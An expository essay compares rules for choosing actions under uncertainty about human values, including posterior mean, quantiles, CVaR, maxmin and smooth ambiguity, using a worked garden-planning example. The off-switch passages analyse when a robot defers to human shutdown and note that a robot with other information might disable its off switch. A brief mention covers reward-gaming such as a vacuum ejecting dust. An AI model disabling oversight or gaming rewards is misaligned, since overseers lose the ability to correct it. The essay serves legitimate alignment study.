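# Choosing actions when unsure what humans value: posterior mean, quantile, maxmin and smooth ambiguity rules compared

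## The decision problem and the rules that compete to solve it

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Most of it deals with uncertainty about the world, such as whether it will rain or whether a drug will work. An agent acting for other people, such as a trustee, a planning office or an AI system, may know quite well what each action would bring about but still not know how good that would be, because the evidence about what people value fits more than one account. Which action is best depends on which account is right, and the agent has to choose an action without knowing that.

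Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing an action. An agent can choose the action that does best on average across the accounts of what humans value, judge actions only by the middle or lower end of the range, guard against the worst case, or use a formula that lies between the average and the worst case. If one action is best on every account, all of these rules permit it. They disagree about actions that would be very good on some accounts and very bad on others.

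### Value hypotheses and the evidence for them

A *value hypothesis* is one possible account of what people value, written as a function that assigns numbers to outcomes. Machine learning researchers usually call this a reward function. An action's *score* under a hypothesis is the average of the numbers the hypothesis assigns to the action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The *prior* consists of the probabilities the agent assigns to the hypotheses before seeing the evidence, and the *posterior* consists of those it assigns afterward.

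Nobody observes values directly. What the agent observes is behaviour, and it needs a model of how values produce behaviour before it can reason backwards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even where nobody laid the options out. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running. The act therefore works as a comparison between two courses of events, one in which the robot stops at that moment and one in which it carries on. A demonstration is likewise a choice among all the things the person could have demonstrated. The model assumes that people choose well but not perfectly, so that the probability of choosing option c under reward function r grows exponentially with c's value:

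P(c | r) = exp(κ·r(c)) / Σ exp(κ·r(c′)), where the sum runs over all the options c′.

The number κ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At κ = 0 the choice is random, and as κ grows the best option wins almost every time. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of inference:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r).

Hypotheses that made the observed choice likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

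With two options, and κ absorbed into the scale of r, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

If two options have equal value, the person picks each with probability one half. The probability of picking the better option is 73% if it leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three. Suppose an agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses, one that puts a one point ahead of b and one that puts it one point behind. If the person picks a, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 73%. A second independent choice of a raises it to 88%.

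Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, report that Bradley–Terry is still the predominant model for learning from comparisons, including people's comparisons of language model answers. They observe that only the difference r(a) − r(b) enters the formula, so adding a constant to every value does not change the predicted choice probabilities, and comparisons alone cannot fix a zero point. They also observe that if real preferences do not follow the model, training still returns the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones on the pairs people compared.

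*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written instruction as evidence about what the writer values. In its example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross lawns and dirt paths, and the robot later meets lava, which the engineer never considered. If the robot takes the function literally, it may drive into the lava, because the function gives lava an arbitrary value. The paper instead treats the written function as an observation, which is more likely the better the behaviour it produces in the setting the engineer had in mind, as judged by the true reward function. Because that setting contained no lava, a true reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it explain the written function equally well. The posterior therefore stays spread out over the value of lava, where the engineer gave no guidance.

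Such inference often produces a finite list of weighted reward functions, because agents can typically access the posterior only by sampling from it, as Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) note in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Many systems instead fit only the single reward function that best explains the data, and so ignore the uncertainty when choosing actions.

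The probabilities are also only as reliable as the model of human choice used to compute them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people depart from their own best interests in systematic ways, such as framing effects and loss aversion, which random noise describes poorly. They also cite a problem that is harder to fix. Even a built-in preference for simpler models of human choice cannot rule out that people act against their preferences. An agent with the wrong choice model can become very confident in the wrong hypothesis, and no rule for using the posterior corrects that by itself.

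### Facts, values and disagreement

Jill, a physician, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* values a partial cure at +90, a full cure at +100 and death at −100, which gives drug A an expected value of 90 and the other two 0 each. Jill should prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug. Her uncertainty is entirely factual. She knows how good each outcome is, so there is only one value hypothesis, and the averaging over outcomes is part of calculating each drug's score under that hypothesis.

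Now suppose that Jill knows exactly what each drug does, and that one of them prolongs life but causes constant drowsiness. She does not know how her patient would weigh these effects, and learning more pharmacology would not tell her. Philosophers discuss a purer form of this problem, in which people are unsure what they morally ought to do. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) calls this fundamental normative uncertainty and distinguishes it from uncertainty about what will happen. Jill's uncertainty is less pure, since what a patient cares about is itself a fact about the patient. But it has the same structure, because the function that evaluates outcomes varies from one possibility to the next. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty allows an agent to take plain averages over facts and still be cautious about values.

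Uncertainty about one person's values is easy to confuse with disagreement among many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, model both with the same mathematics. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but that the learning system can't observe, and write it as a variable z, so that the value of option a is u(a, z). The variable can represent one person's passing errors of judgement, which of two objectives a rater had in mind, or which rater answered. In every case the learner sees only the share of comparisons in which people chose option a over option b.

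Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns from customers who mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students miss information they badly need. Averaging everyone's values would have favoured mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their average chance of winning a comparison, a voting rule known as the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, however many there are.

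A table with five columns of 20% each can describe one person whose values the agent has narrowed down to five accounts, or a population of five equal groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) similarly treats a set of utility functions as a committee whose members have different opinions. More evidence about one person shrinks the uncertainty, but the spread across a population that Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate need not shrink even with unlimited data. A loss in one column harms the one person only if that column is the true one, whereas in a population it certainly harms a fifth of the people. A cautious rule therefore insures against a possible harm in the first case and protects the worst-off group in the second, and an argument for using it in one case need not apply to the other.

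Some systems are now designed to separate the ambiguity in people's preference data from the model's uncertainty about what drives the ratings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) extends Bradley–Terry with one random variable for each.

### Five hypotheses and four actions

An imaginary case makes the rules easier to compare. An automated planner runs an old public garden for a small town. A survey, some records of how people use the place and a vague brief from the council leave the planner with five accounts of what the residents value, each with a probability of 20%. It has four options:

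- Action A clears the garden and builds an open-air festival ground.
- Action B turns most of the lawns into playing fields with a café.
- Action C adds paths, lamps and benches.
- Action D mends the gate and otherwise leaves the garden alone.

| Action | Garden as it always was | Quiet | A bit of everything | Sport and play | Festivals above all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | −10 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
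| B | −25 | −5 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| C | −10 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zero stands for the *default*, what happens if the planner does nothing. Action D stays close to the default and improves on it slightly under every account. The five columns are assumed to share a scale, so ten points matter equally in each.

The posterior probability of hypothesis i is pᵢ, and the score of action a under that hypothesis is sᵢ(a). Each rule assigns one number to each action and selects the action with the highest number.

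| Rule | Number to maximise | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | Probability-weighted average score | Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ(a) |
| Quantile | Score at a fixed quantile q | Largest x with P(s(a) ≥ x) ≥ 1 − q |
| Median | Score at the 50% quantile | The same, with q = 0.5 |
| CVaR (conditional value at risk) | Average score over the worst fraction α of the posterior | Maximum over t of: t − (1/α) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, t − sᵢ(a)) |
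| Maxmin | Lowest score over the hypotheses in play | minᵢ sᵢ(a) |
| Smooth ambiguity | Average of an increasing, concave function φ of the scores | Σᵢ pᵢ φ(sᵢ(a)) |
| Exponential smooth | The same, with φ(x) = −exp(−x/β) | −β ln Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−sᵢ(a)/β) |

With five equally likely hypotheses, the median is the middle score, and any quantile below 20% is the lowest score. At exactly 20%, the formula in the table, which follows Javed and colleagues, gives the second-lowest score, while another common definition gives the lowest.

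CVaR exists because a quantile does not reflect how bad the outcomes below it are. For action B, the worst 40% of the posterior consists of the scores −25 and −5, so the CVaR at that fraction is their average, −15. At 30%, the average includes all of the probability on −25 but only half of the probability on −5, which gives about −18.3. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives an equivalent description in which an adversary may reweight the possibilities to the agent's disadvantage but may not multiply any probability by more than 1/α. At 40% the cap is 2.5, so the adversary can raise the two garden hypotheses that score B lowest from 20% to 50% each, and the average for B is again −15. As α shrinks, the cap rises and CVaR falls towards the worst case. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) combines CVaR with the posterior mean,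 using a weight that the user sets.

Maxmin requires no probabilities once someone has chosen the set of hypotheses. That choice matters a great deal, because adding one hypothesis can change the minimum value of every action.

The smooth rule comes from economics. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, apply a function φ to each value before averaging. Because φ is concave, a loss of ten points lowers the result by more than a gain of ten raises it. The exponential version in the last row describes an agent whose caution stays the same when every score rises by an equal amount. Its formula gives a *certainty equivalent*, the sure score that the agent considers exactly as good as the uncertain prospect. For example, a prospect that scores 0 or 20 with equal probability averages 10, but its certainty equivalent is 9.5 when the caution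 parameter β is 100, 5.7 when β is 10, and 0.7 when β is 1. The rule thus approaches the posterior mean as β grows and the worst case as β shrinks. Klibanoff and colleagues likewise describe maxmin as the extreme of their model, with infinite aversion to ambiguity.

### Risk and ambiguity

All the cautious rules assume that a spread across hypotheses should be treated differently from ordinary chance. The best-known argument for this involves bets on one ball drawn from an urn of 90, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black, but would rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

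No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black suggests that black has a probability below one third. Preferring "black or yellow", which has a probability of exactly two thirds, to "red or yellow" suggests that black has a probability above one third. The choices also violate the *sure-thing principle*, an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage, who at one point chose against it himself. It says that a result two bets share should not affect the choice between them. Both bets in the first pair pay nothing on yellow and both bets in the second pay $100 on yellow, but the pairs are otherwise identical.

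Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who devised the bet, thought the pattern was too deliberate to dismiss as a mistake. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he described people who do not expect the worst but act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they estimate. The red bet involves *risk*, meaning that the odds are known, while the black bet involves *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about which odds apply.

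Suppose the 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 in both cases. A bet on black wins with probability 2/3 or 0, which also averages 1/3, so an agent that maximises the average is indifferent. Maxmin favours red because its worst case is 1/3, against 0 for black. The smooth ambiguity rule with any strictly concave φ also favours red. In the second pair, "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 in both cases, while "red or yellow" wins with probability 1/3 or 1, so both cautious rules favour "black or yellow", which is again the common choice.

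The garden planner's problem has the same structure, with value hypotheses in place of possible urns. Whether it deserves the same treatment is open to dispute, because the planner has assigned each hypothesis a probability of 20%. Someone who treats these probabilities like lottery odds has little reason to abandon the posterior mean. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest, by contrast, that a best guess of 20% about which expert is right is less well informed than a 20% chance in a known lottery, so a person may reasonably be more careful with it. They grant that the normative case is debatable. Their model also concerns rival probabilities for events, with one fixed utility function, so applying it to rival *values* is a further step that depends heavily on the common scale.

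### Standards of comparison

*Safety* means avoiding very bad outcomes under the true values. It depends on the score in the true column, whatever the agent believes, and that column may be missing from the table. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) similarly points out that planning for the worst case within a set of probability distributions offers no protection if the true distribution lies outside the set.

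*Overconservatism* means forgoing clear gains. A planner that only mends the gate, rather than also adding the paths and benches, gives up five to eight points on four of the five hypotheses to avoid a loss of ten on the fifth. Whether that is prudent or wasteful depends on how bad a loss of ten is, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Overconservatism is an old worry in machine learning, and Javed and colleagues report that earlier maxmin methods sometimes led to overly pessimistic behaviour.

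*Exploitability* covers several ways in which a rule can turn into a weakness. One needs no opponent. An agent that searches hard for a high score under a flawed objective tends to find the places where the objective is wrong, like the vacuum cleaner in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. (When the objective is a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how people would rate an AI system's output, researchers speak of overoptimisation once the predicted rating keeps rising while true quality falls.)

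A second weakness is that an agent may accept a series of offers, each acceptable under its rule when it arrives, that together leave it worse off than if it had refused them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof that agents who do not maximise expected utility must be either inconsistent over time or unwilling to judge plans by their consequences alone. Defenders of the other rules reply either that the argument does not apply to their rule or that the drawback is acceptable.

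People can also exploit an agent by misreporting their preferences. Voters can gain this way under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the people who supply comparisons to a reward model have the same incentive. In the garden, a resident who mildly prefers playing fields to a festival ground may do better by ranking the festival ground last, below options the resident likes less.

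## The case for the posterior mean

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, supports maximising an average by arguing that a decision rule should consider every possible result of an act, not only the best, worst or most likely, and weight each in proportion to its probability. In the garden, the festival ground's five scores add up to 80, so action A has a mean of 16. The paths and benches of action C average 4, the playing fields of action B average 2.4, and mending the gate averages 1. The posterior-mean rule therefore picks the festival ground by a wide margin, and its defenders have to explain why that is reasonable when the festival ground would be a loss under two of the five hypotheses.

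### Values as one more unknown

In Savage's theory, an action is a list of consequences, one for each possible state of the world. The Bayesian argument starts by making the correct account of people's values part of the state. A planner may not know whether it will rain or whether the residents want quiet. On this view, both are uncertainty about the state, so the planner should handle them in the same way.

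The sure-thing principle then applies to value hypotheses. Suppose that three hypotheses are equally likely, and that two actions have the same score, x, under one of them:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | x | 0 | 10 |
| Q | x | 4 | 5 |

Both actions score x under hypothesis 1, so x should not affect the choice. P's mean is a third of a point higher whatever x is, but x does change the result under the median and maxmin rules. The median rule chooses Q if x is −10 (a median of 4 against 0) and P if x is 20 (10 against 5). Maxmin is indifferent if x is −10 and chooses Q if x is 20.

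The smooth ambiguity rule passes this test, because it adds up φ(s) one hypothesis at a time and x contributes equally to both totals. To rule it out, a Bayesian needs the *independence axiom*, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in 1944 to derive expected utility for lotteries with known odds. Under this axiom, mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes how the two rank. So if an agent is indifferent between two actions, a coin toss between them must be as good as either.

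Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. One action scores 20 under the first and 0 under the second, and another action scores the reverse. The exponential smooth rule with β = 10 values each action at 5.7. A fair coin toss between them scores 10 under both hypotheses, because scores are averaged over factual chance, so the rule values the toss at 10. An agent using this rule would give up four points to toss the coin, even though it must then take one of two actions that it values at 5.7. The posterior-mean rule values both actions and the toss at 10.

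A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives another argument for averaging. Suppose that the ranking of lotteries under each hypothesis and the agent's overall ranking all obey the axioms of expected utility, and that the agent is indifferent between any two options that are equally good under every hypothesis. Then its overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the scores. Harsanyi was writing about the members of a society rather than hypotheses about one person, and so was Broome (1990) in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. The theorem does not determine the weights, and setting them equal to the posterior probabilities requires a common scale for the scores.

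Critics reject different premises. People who favour quantile or maxmin rules reject the sure-thing principle because they think the safety of a prospect depends on all its possible results together, so x can matter. People who favour the smooth rule can accept the principle across hypotheses but deny that doubt about values is like a coin toss. They think the toss is worth giving something up for because it guarantees an even chance of a good result whichever hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes challenges to the other assumptions of expected utility theory: some goods may be impossible to compare, some may be infinitely valuable, and an agent's evidence may not support precise probabilities.

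### Expected expected utility and expected choiceworthiness

In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (2003), the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked when the axioms of decision theory justify the rule. He described it as maximising *expected expected utility*, because it averages over outcomes and then over utility functions. Designers of systems that question users about their preferences had already proposed using it. Boutilier warned that the resulting decisions depend on exactly how each utility function is represented. For example, doubling every number in one column of the garden table would double that hypothesis's influence without changing how it ranks the actions.

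Moral philosophers have made a similar proposal for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option. They recommend the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by the person's confidence in each theory, when the theories can be compared on one scale.

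In one of their cases, Susan has three ways to use a medicine and thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is as likely to matter morally as not. The first option is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, the second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. MacAskill and colleagues think Susan should choose the third, even though she is certain it is not the best option. The case has the same structure as Jill's choice of drug, but Susan is uncertain about morality rather than medicine.

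A rule of following one's most probable theory could never recommend that compromise. Its recommendations also depend on how finely people divide theories. Under that rule, someone who is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a rival should follow utilitarianism. If she then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%, she should switch to the rival, even if both versions recommend the same act. The same objection applies to machine learning systems that keep only the most probable reward function. Splitting one hypothesis into two with the same scores and the same total probability does not change an average.

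MacAskill and colleagues also argue directly that moral and factual uncertainty deserve the same treatment. It makes sense to pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the thousandth digit of π is 7, even though truths of arithmetic are necessary truths, so the possibility that moral truths are necessary too is no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. Their second example is Sophie, who is sure that she should not eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which attributes make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to put a lot of effort into finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre.

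Sophie's case counts against a smooth rule that takes plain averages over facts and is cautious only about values, but it doesn't show that plain averaging is right. MacAskill and colleagues say they are open to the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of expected utility if it applies to facts and values alike. An agent that is cautious about both can accept the whole argument from equal treatment and still refuse to build the festival ground. To rule out such an agent, a defender of the mean must again rely on the independence axiom or a similar principle.

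### Why uncertainty alone adds no caution

Let rᵢ(o) be the number that hypothesis i assigns to outcome o, and let P(o | a) be the probability that action a leads to o. The posterior mean of action a is

Σᵢ pᵢ Σₒ P(o | a) rᵢ(o) = Σₒ P(o | a) [ Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ(o) ].

The two sides differ only in the order of addition. The expression in square brackets is a single reward function, the average of all the hypotheses, so an agent that maximises the posterior mean acts exactly like one that is certain of this function.

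Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used this result to advise patients on prenatal testing. Their system had to handle more than 70 possible outcomes, and a patient's feelings about miscarriage or having a child with Down's syndrome could change the best decision. It started from a distribution of utility functions, which could come from databases of earlier patients, and found the best plan by using the average utility of each outcome in an ordinary decision model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, note that the same holds for an agent making a sequence of decisions, as long as it cannot learn more about its reward function.

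In that situation, the width of the posterior has no effect on behaviour. A planner that is sure the festival ground is worth 16 points builds it, and so does a planner whose hypotheses put its value anywhere from −30 to 100. If the robot that meets lava has a posterior for lava's value spread evenly around zero, it treats lava like harmless ground worth zero, and its uncertainty gives it no reason to go around.

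### What learning changes

The result is different when the agent can find something out before it acts. *Good's theorem*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, concerns an agent that can make a free observation with possible results e₁, e₂ and so on. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then maximises the mean,

Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ E[s(a) | eₖ] ≥ maxₐ E[s(a)].

The left side is the expected score of observing first and then choosing, and the right side is the expected score of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could ignore the observation and take the action it would have taken anyway. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the left side is strictly larger unless the same actions remain best whatever the result. Torsell traces versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper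 by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose the garden planner can ask whether the residents want festivals above all, and get a truthful answer. The answer has a 20% chance of being yes, in which case the planner builds the festival ground and scores 100 points. If the answer is no, the festival ground averages −5 over the other four hypotheses and the paths and benches average 2.75, so the planner chooses the paths and benches. The expected score is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 2.75 = 22.2, which is 6.2 points more than the planner would expect without asking. A planner certain of the averaged function would expect no gain from the question.

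The system that Chajewska and colleagues built picks the question with the highest expected benefit, updates its distribution when the patient answers, and stops when the expected loss from using its current recommendation falls below a set threshold. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* adds that an agent can safely skip a question whose burden outweighs its benefit.

Some alternatives to the mean lack this guarantee. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible existing decision theories for them. Such an agent may prefer not to receive free evidence, which counts against a rule meant to handle uncertainty more carefully.

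The off-switch game applies the value of information to human oversight. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U, which the human knows but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always makes the right decision, a robot that maximises expected value never does worse by letting the human decide. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, it does strictly better.

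If the proposed action is to build the festival ground, doing so at once has an expected score of 16. If the planner instead proposes it to a council that knows what the residents value, the council stops it in the two cases where it would do harm, and the expected score rises to (0 + 0 + 5 + 15 + 100)/5 = 24. The gain of 8 points is the expected harm the council prevents, (30 + 10)/5. The planner defers because a refusal would be evidence that its estimate was wrong, not because it has any special aversion to harm.

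If the council makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whatever the true values are, deferring is worth 24(1 − ε) − 8ε = 24 − 32ε. At an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 20.8, which is still more than the 16 from acting alone. At 25% the two are equal, and above that the planner does better by acting alone. A planner that was certain the festival ground was worth 16 would lose by deferring to a council that made any mistakes.

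Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows the action. The robot's gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(human overrules the robot).

The derivative π′(U) measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's value. The first term is therefore large when the robot is unsure and the human is discerning. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human's interventions were unrelated to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

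In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its variance matched that of the correct posterior. Making it more uncertain than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. The incentive to defer also disappears as the robot becomes certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

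Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach similar conclusions in a model where the robot learns from the human's reported preferences. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the human's values, though doing so does not guarantee that it will. They add that a person choosing between options she finds incomparable may choose differently on different days. The robot will treat this inconsistency as error, which weakens its reason to defer to her.

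### Small probabilities of enormous scores

If the planner can't ask anyone, it builds the festival ground because the festival hypothesis gives that action 100 points. Without that hypothesis, the festival ground would be the worst of the four actions. If the other four hypotheses stay equally likely, the festival hypothesis needs a probability of only about 8% for the festival ground to beat the paths and benches. If the hypothesis gave the festival ground a million points instead of 100, a probability of one in 100,000 would be enough.

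This is the *fanaticism* objection. An agent that maximises the mean can act on a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, which gives the lie a score of +9.99, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong no matter what it achieves. If the absolutist theory gives the lie a score of minus infinity, the mean is minus infinity too, and would be even if Doug's confidence in that theory were one in a billion.

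The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that Doug could accept this conclusion, or that he should have had at most an infinitesimal degree of belief in such a theory. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. They think absolutism is mistaken but plausible enough that some evidence could count in its favour. Nor can Doug just accept the conclusion, because he should also give some probability to a theory on which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely bad and some of being infinitely good, so the averages are undefined and the rule recommends nothing.

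MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that factual uncertainty creates the same problem. Someone who gives any probability to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers faces it when deciding whether to go to church. They say that no solution is wholly satisfactory, and expect the best one to work for both facts and values. This answers the charge that averaging over values is peculiarly defective, but a planner with a million-point hypothesis still has to choose an action.

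They also question Doug's assumption that utilitarianism and absolutism agree on the value of saving a life. He could instead assume that they agree on how bad a lie is, which would make saving lives enormously important under utilitarianism. Even a little confidence in this way of comparing the theories is enough for the average to favour lying. This reply works only if the agent's uncertainty about the scale happens to offset the extreme hypothesis.

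A more direct remedy is to bound the scores. If no score in the garden could exceed 30, the festival ground would average 2 and the planner would choose the paths and benches. Bounds also deal with cases in which every score is finite but the average isn't. Suppose there is an endless list of hypotheses, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that an action scores 2, 4, 8 and so on under them. Each hypothesis adds one point to the average, so the average is infinite. This is the St. Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713.

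Wakker's (1993) *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* describes bounded utility as a restriction found throughout the literature on theorems like Savage's, and shows how to do without it. MacAskill and colleagues object that with bounded scores the right choice can depend oddly on facts about the past, and that the recommendations become bizarre near the bound. In the garden example, a cap of 30 would make the planner indifferent between a festival ground worth 30 and one worth 100, which is a serious mistake if the residents do want festivals above all. Ignoring very small probabilities is another option, but it requires a cut-off, and it would not affect the original table, where the festival hypothesis has a probability of 20%.

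### The optimizer's curse

The score of 100 may be an error. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose three actions all have a true value of zero, and the agent's estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so the agent will overestimate the value of the action it picks by that amount on average.

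The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrected some of their simulated figures. In the corrected figures, the expected disappointment still shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move further apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which one looks best.

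Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the errors have variance v, the posterior mean after seeing an estimate x is

m + [τ² / (τ² + v)] · (x − m).

The noisier the estimate, the further this moves it towards m. In the example with three worthless actions, the true values do not vary, so τ² is zero and every estimate shrinks to zero. If the prior and the error model are correct, the posterior mean equals the average true value of an action given everything the agent has seen. An agent that chooses the action with the highest posterior mean is then not disappointed on average, because that mean already accounts for the evidence that made the action look good.

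Suppose nobody has ever held a festival in the garden and the 100 is a rough guess. If the prior for that score is centred on zero and the guess's error variance is three times the prior variance, the 100 shrinks to 25. With the other scores unchanged, the festival ground's average falls from 16 to 1, and the paths and benches win with 4. The planner is still maximising the posterior mean, but the guess no longer dominates because the planner has accounted for how unreliable it is.

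The correction needs a good prior, and an agent may have little to base one on. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar article the blogger co-wrote a year later. This method can estimate the prior from the alternatives themselves, shrinking each action's estimate towards the typical value of similar actions. If the agent overestimates that typical value or the accuracy of its estimates, it shrinks them too little and remains too optimistic about whatever it chooses. A larger set of actions makes this worse because it creates more chances for a large error, and a system searching for the output that a reward model rates highest may compare thousands of outputs.

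## The case for the median or a low quantile

The festival ground wins under the posterior-mean rule because of a single score of 100, which may be an error. Such an error doesn't affect the median rule, because the festival ground's median is 5 whether its highest score is 100, 16 or a million. The playing fields have a median of 12, the paths and benches 7 and the mended gate 1, so the planner builds the playing fields.

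A planner that wants more protection can use a lower quantile. At the 25% quantile, the festival ground counts as −10, the playing fields as −5, the paths and benches as 6 and the gate as 1, so the planner adds the paths and benches.

### Reading a score off the distribution

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives the definition that economists now use. Applied to value hypotheses, the τ-quantile of action a is

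Qτ(a) = the smallest x such that P(s(a) ≤ x) ≥ τ.

To find it, sort the action's scores from lowest to highest, add up their probabilities in that order, and stop at the score where the total reaches τ. At τ = 0 the quantile is the lowest score with any probability, which makes maxmin one end of the family. The other end, τ = 1, judges each action by its best score. In the garden, raising τ moves the choice through all four actions:

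| τ | Score that counts | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | Lowest | −30 | −25 | −10 | 1 | D |
| Above 20%, up to 40% | Second-lowest | −10 | −5 | 6 | 1 | C |
| Above 40%, up to 60% | Middle | 5 | 12 | 7 | 1 | B |
| Above 60%, up to 80% | Second-highest | 15 | 14 | 8 | 1 | A |
| Above 80% | Highest | 100 | 16 | 9 | 1 | A |

A "quantilizer" ranks actions by a single score and picks one at random from the top fraction, so it is not a quantile rule, despite its name.

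### Why only the order of the scores matters

Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1988, looked for sensible rules that use only the order of the scores and not their sizes. Let m be any strictly increasing function, and apply it to every score in the table. The order of the scores stays the same, so the same hypothesis still sits at the quantile, and

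Qτ(m(s(a))) = m(Qτ(s(a))).

The ranking of the actions therefore stays the same too. Suppose m turns 100 into 20 and leaves every other score alone. The festival ground's mean drops from 16 to 0 and the posterior-mean rule switches to the paths and benches, but the median rule still picks the playing fields. Keeping the same ranking is useful when an agent can tell which of two results is better but not by how much. Rostek's examples include letter grades and careers, where any numbers an analyst assigned would be arbitrary and could decide the choice.

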